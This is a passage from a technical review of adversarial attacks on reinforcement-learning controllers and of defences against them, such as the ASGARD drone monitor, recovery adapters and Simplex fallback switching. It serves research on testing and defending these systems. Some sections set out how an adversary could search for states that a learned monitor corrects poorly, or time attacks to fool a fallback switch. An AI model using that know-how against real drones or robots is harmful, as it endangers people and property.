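Korkmaz suggests that training against pixel attacks leaves agents vulnerable to broad changes, such as shifts in brightness, because these attacks mostly add fine detail to an image. Her frequency analysis shows that the two kinds of disturbance differ in this way, but not that the difference causes the agents to fail.

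The argument depends on the curves for which she varied the strength of each change. Her table for two games, BankHeist and Pong, uses a single strength for each change, and nearly every change ruined the scores of all three kinds of agent, so those results cannot be used to rank the agents. The clearest exception favours adversarial training, since blurring in BankHeist reduced the ordinary agent's score by 98 per cent and the SA-DDQN agent's by 0.3 per cent.

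This evidence is indirect for action perturbations, because SA-DDQN and RADIAL change how a network responds to pixels, whereas an agent trained against altered commands receives accurate observations throughout. The closest comparisons for actions and forces are the tests with changed masses by Pinto and colleagues and Tessler and colleagues. In those tests, by contrast, the hardened agents usually did better, although Inverted Pendulum was an exception. But a change in a robot's mass is the kind of change these methods aim to cover.

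A direct test would be to train one agent against small command changes and another without them, then expose both to disturbances absent from training, such as delayed commands, a locked joint or a tilted floor. The tester should vary the strength of each disturbance, as Korkmaz did, because at a single strength both agents may succeed or both may fail.

### Attacking the hardened policy again

The decisive check on adversarial training is to attack the finished policy with a new adversary. A tester can do this in five steps:

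1. Freeze the hardened policy, along with an ordinary policy trained for the same number of steps.
2. Build a new adversary for each of them, using several seeds if the adversary has to learn.
3. Include at least one attack of a different kind from the one used in training. A policy hardened against MAS should also face a learned Q-function or a trained adversarial policy.
4. Repeat the attacks at limits below, at and above the training limit, with random interference of the same size as a control.
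5. Report the lowest return found at each limit, next to the return without interference.

The second step matters because an adversary that has lost to a policy may only need more training to beat it. Giving each policy its own adversary also keeps the comparison fair, since an attack designed for one may work poorly against the other.

The main experiments on the four methods meet these standards to different degrees.

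| Experiments | Attack on the finished policy | Limits outside the training range |
|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues | New adversary of the same kind | None, but changed mass and friction |
| Tessler and colleagues | Random actions only | Several probabilities of a random action |
| Tan and colleagues | MAS, recalculated for the new policy | None |
| Nie and colleagues | New Q-functions for every policy | Yes, on Walker |

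In the test by Pinto and colleagues, RARL policies did better than ordinary ones against the new adversaries. They note that the policies had trained against similar adversaries, so the result shows that the policies can withstand more than one adversary, but not that they are robust in general.

Nie and colleagues came closest to the full check. They trained TD3 policies on Walker with a limit of 0.2, then attacked them at four limits. These are the returns under the strongest attack:

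| Limit in the test | Ordinary policy | Hardened policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,492 | 4,099 |
| 0.2 | 740 | 1,172 |
| 0.3 | 359 | 827 |
| 0.4 | 95 | 351 |

The hardened policy, trained with a limit of 0.2, did better at every limit, including the two it had not trained for. It kept 87 per cent of its normal return of about 4,725 at a limit of 0.1, but only 25 per cent at 0.2.

Random interference lowers scores much less than an adversary does. At a limit of 0.4, twice the limit used in its training, the hardened policy scored 4,079 when every motor command was shifted by the full amount in a random direction, but only 351 against an adversary. The ordinary policy scored 1,508 under the same random interference. Testing with random interference alone would therefore greatly overstate how well the hardened policy withstands attacks at this limit.

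Nie and colleagues trained policies on Walker with several perturbation limits and tested them at a limit of 0.2. Training limits between 0.20 and 0.25 worked best overall, so there was little to gain from training with larger ones.

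## Correcting actions and recovering while the agent runs

A policy trained to withstand interference still can't control its commands after sending them. Even when it picks a sensible command, the motors may receive a harmful one, and the effect appears only in the next observation, after the machine has moved. The policy may then be able to compensate, if the motors have spare strength and the changes are no larger than those used in training. Nie and colleagues' walker, which was trained this way, lost most of its return even when the changes were only as large as the training limit, and an attacker has no reason to stay within that limit.

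While the agent is running, the remaining tasks are to notice when the machine is not moving as commanded, correct the command, and return the machine to a state the policy can handle.

### Noticing that the motion is wrong

At every step, a detector can use a model of the machine to predict the next state and compare it with the actual one. If a policy pushes a 1-kilogram cart with 5 newtons for 0.02 seconds, the cart's velocity should change by 0.1 metres per second. If it changes by only 0.08, the cart received about 4 newtons.

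Measurement error slows the comparison because the detector has to average over many steps to expose a small, constant push. If each reading of the change in velocity has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the effect of a missing newton reaches four standard errors after 16 steps, and that of a missing half-newton only after 64. The weaker interference acts at half the force but for four times as long before the alarm, so it changes the cart's velocity by twice as much in total, unless the policy corrects for it first.

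A worn motor, a gust of wind or a heavier load also produces a mismatch in this comparison, so a detector that treats every mismatch as an attack will raise many false alarms.

An early approach used unexpected rewards, rather than unexpected motion, to detect attacks. In *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries*, Havens, Jiang and Sarkar (2018) trained two sub-policies, one for normal conditions and one for attacks, and a master agent that chose between them. The master received only the *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse an action turned out than expected. On a simulated inverted pendulum, with attacks that lasted 5,000 steps and then stopped for 10,000, the master learned to use one sub-policy during attacks and the other between them.

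The attacks altered observations at random, and the agent kept learning throughout. In the main comparison, an oracle signalled when an attack was under way. With long attacks, the two sub-policies scored 0.55 during training, compared with 0.24 for a single policy, on a scale where normal performance is close to 1.

Havens and colleagues acknowledge that their method reacts late because the agent must first receive an unexpected reward. That is a serious weakness against steering, where the reward may look normal until the machine is already in trouble, while unexpected motion shows up sooner.

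### A monitor between the policy and the motors

*ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) corrects a drone's commands before they reach the motors. The policy sends four commands: pitch moves the drone forwards or backwards, roll moves it sideways, thrust moves it up or down, and gain scales its overall speed. A "teacher" first learns to correct these commands using information about attacks that a real drone would not have, and a "student" then learns to do so without that information.

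1. The teacher's *encoder*, a neural network, receives the drone's position, orientation and velocities, along with details of the attack, such as which command it alters, by how much and for how long. It compresses all of this into 15 numbers.
2. The policy learns with PPO to pick the four commands from those 15 numbers. A further output predicts the next state the drone should reach if the commands arrive intact.
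3. The simulated attack alters the commands. A small network called the *monitor* receives the altered commands, the 15 numbers and the expected next state, and learns to output the commands the policy originally chose. Its training includes steps without an attack, so that it also learns to pass on intact commands unchanged.
4. The student's encoder learns to produce the same 15 numbers from the last 80 steps of the drone's states and executed actions. A second monitor learns to match the teacher's corrections, and the policy stays the same.

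In flight, the student's encoder, the policy and the second monitor run at every step. If the policy predicts that the drone will climb but the thrust command would make it sink, the monitor can correct the command before the drone moves. The system has no separate alarm, so it doesn't have to determine whether an attack is taking place.

### How the drone did

Salehi and Pattabiraman tested a simulated quadrotor that had to fly to randomly placed points. The attacks added biases to one command or to all four. They compared their method with a *plain controller*, which had neither an encoder nor a monitor, and with ARMOR (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a teacher-and-student system designed to protect drones against false sensor readings.

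| Command attacked | Plain controller: success / crashes | ARMOR: success / crashes | ASGARD: success / crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 18% / 69% | 25% / 57% | 95% / 0% |
| Roll | 19% / 80% | 23% / 75% | 94% / 0% |
| Thrust | 61% / 3% | 68% / 0% | 97% / 0% |
| Gain | 64% / 35% | 85% / 14% | 94% / 0% |
| All four | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 67% / 10% |

With one command under attack, success averaged about 40 per cent for the plain controller, 50 per cent for ARMOR and 95 per cent for ASGARD. The attack on all four commands did the most damage even though its biases were at most 1 in either direction, compared with up to 4 for pitch, 5 for thrust and 15 for gain in the single-command attacks.

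A mission counted as a success if the drone came within 5 metres of its target without crashing or running out of time. During the attacks, the drones' average distance from the target was below 0.7 metres in every row of the table, even when every drone crashed. Success therefore mostly measures whether the drone stayed in the air rather than how precisely it flew.

Salehi and Pattabiraman also trained ASGARD and ARMOR on attacks against a single command and tested them on attacks against the other commands. For comparison, the table includes the plain controller's success rates from the main test.

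| Trained on | Tested on | Plain controller | ARMOR | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Roll | 19% | 18% | 80% |
| Pitch | Thrust | 61% | 50% | 60% |
| Pitch | Gain | 64% | 80% | 91% |
| Gain | Pitch | 18% | 16% | 44% |
| Gain | Roll | 19% | 14% | 81% |
| Gain | Thrust | 61% | 64% | 96% |

ASGARD usually generalized well to attacks on commands that had not been attacked in training. But after training on pitch attacks, it did no better than the plain controller against thrust attacks, and after training on gain attacks, it failed more than half of the missions with altered pitch.

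In the last test, the bias on the roll command grew gradually, either continuously or in small steps. The drone completed every mission with ASGARD and crashed in every one with ARMOR. Salehi and Pattabiraman call these attacks stealthy, but they did not test whether a detector or an operator would notice them.

### What the comparison with ARMOR leaves out

ARMOR's threat model excluded tampering with actuators and onboard software. ARMOR succeeded in 88 per cent of missions on average against the sensor attacks it was built for, with no crashes. Salehi and Pattabiraman retrained it on altered commands, which makes the comparison fairer, but it still could not correct a command after the policy had sent it.

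The two systems' students also receive different inputs. ASGARD's receives past actions as well as past states, so it can compare what the drone was told to do with what it did, while ARMOR's, as Dash and colleagues describe it, receives only past states. The plain controller lacks both the encoder and the monitor, so comparing ASGARD with it doesn't separate their effects. Testing ASGARD with its encoder but no monitor would show how much the corrections add. Without that test, it is hard to accept the claim that ARMOR fails mainly because it lacks a correction stage.

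Salehi and Pattabiraman also did not test a policy made robust specifically to altered commands, such as those of Tessler and colleagues or Nie and colleagues. They chose ARMOR as the strongest available baseline because it had beaten adversarial training in earlier tests, but those tests used sensor attacks, and ARMOR's margin over RARL was 88 to 83 per cent. The argument that a robust policy is not enough therefore depends more on where the tampering happens than on these results.

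A simpler defence is also worth testing. The policy computes its commands from the 15 numbers alone, and ASGARD's monitor, which learns to approximate those commands, receives the same numbers. If the policy doesn't choose commands at random, a protected second copy of it could recompute them exactly and ignore the ones that arrived.

*Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026) tested a small learning agent that kept three copies of its table of Q-values and used a vote among them. The vote repaired damage to any one copy, but it did not protect the inputs the copies shared or the code that counted the votes.

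ASGARD has a similar gap. Salehi and Pattabiraman assume that an intruder cannot change the memory holding the encoder, the policy and the monitor. But the monitor, like the policy, produces a new output at every step, and that output has to travel to the motors. The monitor can't repair a command that someone alters on the way. Placing the monitor close to the motors reduces the opportunity for tampering but does not eliminate it.

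### Attacking the monitor too

The attacks on ASGARD used biases from preset ranges, but a real adversary might instead search for the changes that its monitor handles worst. *Optimal Actuator Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to design actuator attacks that are hard to notice, and criticises an earlier learned defence for being designed against one particular attacker.

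A tester can treat the encoder, the policy and the monitor together as the victim, freeze all three, and train an adversary that alters the commands between the policy and the monitor. It helps to first measure how much of a change the monitor lets through. If the monitor removes 90 per cent of every bias, a bias of 4 reaches the motors as 0.4, and the adversary effectively has a tenth of its original budget. But the monitor is a neural network and may remove 99 per cent in one state and 20 per cent in another. An adversary would steer the drone towards the second state, which the drone may never reach under random biases.

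The experiments also used only one simulated drone. On real hardware, sensor noise and delays would make the student's history less reliable, and the monitor might then alter correct commands. A test should therefore include flights without an attack and report how often the monitor changes the command and by how much.

### Recovering from states that an attack has caused

Correcting commands prevents further damage, but the machine may already be in a bad state. Wu and colleagues used restored simulator states to show how an adversarial patch leaves a robot arm in such a state. They also trained a *recovery adapter*, a small set of extra weights that changes how the policy responds in these states.

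Candidate states for training came from one, two and five chunks of commands (0.4, 0.8 and 2 seconds) after the patch first affected the commands. A state qualified only if the original policy finished the task from there with the patch removed and failed with it present. On LIBERO-Long, 151 of 303 states qualified. The adapted policy received the patched image and learned to output the commands that the original policy would have given for the clean image. Training also included ordinary demonstrations to preserve the policy's normal skill.

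The tests used new patches, which stayed in view after the adapter took over.

| Task set | No defence | Adapter on after 1 chunk | Adapter on after 5 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 7.7% | 47.4% | 20.5% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 21.4% | 88.1% | 39.3% |

Waiting 1.6 seconds longer reduced the number of successes by more than half on both sets. Without an attack, the adapter didn't reduce the success rate, which stayed above 93 per cent on both.

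These rates come from 26 episodes on LIBERO-Long and 28 on LIBERO-Goal, averaged over three training runs. The adapter was also no better than ordinary adversarial fine-tuning, which added patches to images from normal demonstrations. That method reached 48.7 per cent after one chunk on LIBERO-Long and 85.7 per cent on LIBERO-Goal, so collecting states from real attacks brought no clear benefit. The delay mattered much more than the choice between these training methods.

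The adapter is of little use against altered commands, because it learns to compensate for misleading images and an action perturbation leaves the image accurate. The effect of delay is more likely to apply to action perturbations, since altered commands also move the arm and the objects further off course the longer they continue.

### Why the delay belongs next to the recovery rate

The adapter does not detect attacks. Wu and colleagues switched it on at a fixed time, so 47.4 per cent is the success rate with a perfect detector that always takes exactly one chunk to detect an attack. A real detector would miss some attacks and detect others late.

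Suppose one detector catches 90 per cent of attacks after five chunks, and another catches only 70 per cent but does so after one. On LIBERO-Long, if missed attacks succeed as often as they do against an undefended policy, the overall success rates would be:

- slow detector: 0.9 × 20.5 + 0.1 × 7.7 = 19 per cent
- fast detector: 0.7 × 47.4 + 0.3 × 7.7 = 35 per cent

Comparing detection rates alone would favour the worse system. This calculation assumes that the attacks a detector catches are no easier to recover from than the ones it misses, so a full test should run the detector and the recovery method together.

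The tester also has to state the point from which detection delay is measured. Wu and colleagues measure it from when the patch first has a lasting effect on the commands. On LIBERO-Long, this typically happened at step 58 of the episode, almost three seconds after the patch appeared. The same detector would look far slower if its delay were measured from the patch's appearance. For an action perturbation, the natural starting point is the first altered command.

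### Handing over to a simpler controller

A machine can also switch to a second controller. In the *Simplex architecture*, designed for safety-critical systems, a simple and well-understood controller stands by while a more capable one runs the machine. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller can't recover.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied the architecture to a real pendulum that a neural network kept upright. Their monitor checked every 2 milliseconds how close the pendulum was to the edge of the recoverable region. When the network drove the pendulum towards instability after a strong push, a simple controller took over and steadied it, and the network then resumed control. This tested the switch against a brief disturbance, whereas an adversary can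 keep altering commands.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to an action attack in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. They reversed the turning commands of a wheeled robot's main controller, so that it steered away from its path, and required the robot to stay within 1 metre of the path. The monitor predicted where the current command would lead and switched to a fallback controller if no fallback could recover from there.

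Predicting one 0.05-second step ahead was enough in simulations that matched the monitor's own model, but not in a more realistic simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise. The table gives the largest deviations on a circular path, across two fallback controllers and several settings.

| Prediction | Largest deviation from the path |
|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds ahead | 1.8 to 3.3 metres |
| 0.25 seconds ahead | 1.0 to 1.2 metres |
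| 0.5 seconds ahead | 0.7 to 0.8 metres |
| 0.75 seconds ahead | 0.4 to 0.5 metres |

Predicting further ahead makes the robot safer, but the robot also hands over control sooner and uses its main controller less. The main controller in these simulations was an ordinary path-following rule, not a reinforcement learning policy, and the fault was the same every time. An adversary that knew the prediction time could look for commands that appear safe until it is too late to recover.

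The switch to the fallback has to allow for every source of delay. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), a paper on learned control of mobile phone networks, includes the time the monitor needs to work out the current state in this delay. For example, if a robot under attack drifts at 0.5 metres per second, detection and switching take 0.6 seconds, and the fallback needs 0.4 metres to stop the drift, the monitor has to act at least 0.7 metres before the limit.

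Al-Eryani also proves that an adversary that controls enough of the monitor's measurements can make a safe course and an unsafe one look identical to any monitor that relies on them. Even if the measurements are accurate, an adversary that can push the system to the switching point can decide when the fallback takes over. This may be enough for an adversary that wants to stop a delivery robot rather than crash it.

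Jäger and colleagues reversed the commands before they reached the switch, so the fallback's commands reached the wheels intact. If the tampering happens between the switch and the wheels, it affects the fallback too. The fallback then needs a separate route to the motors or a way to stop the machine without them, such as a mechanical brake.
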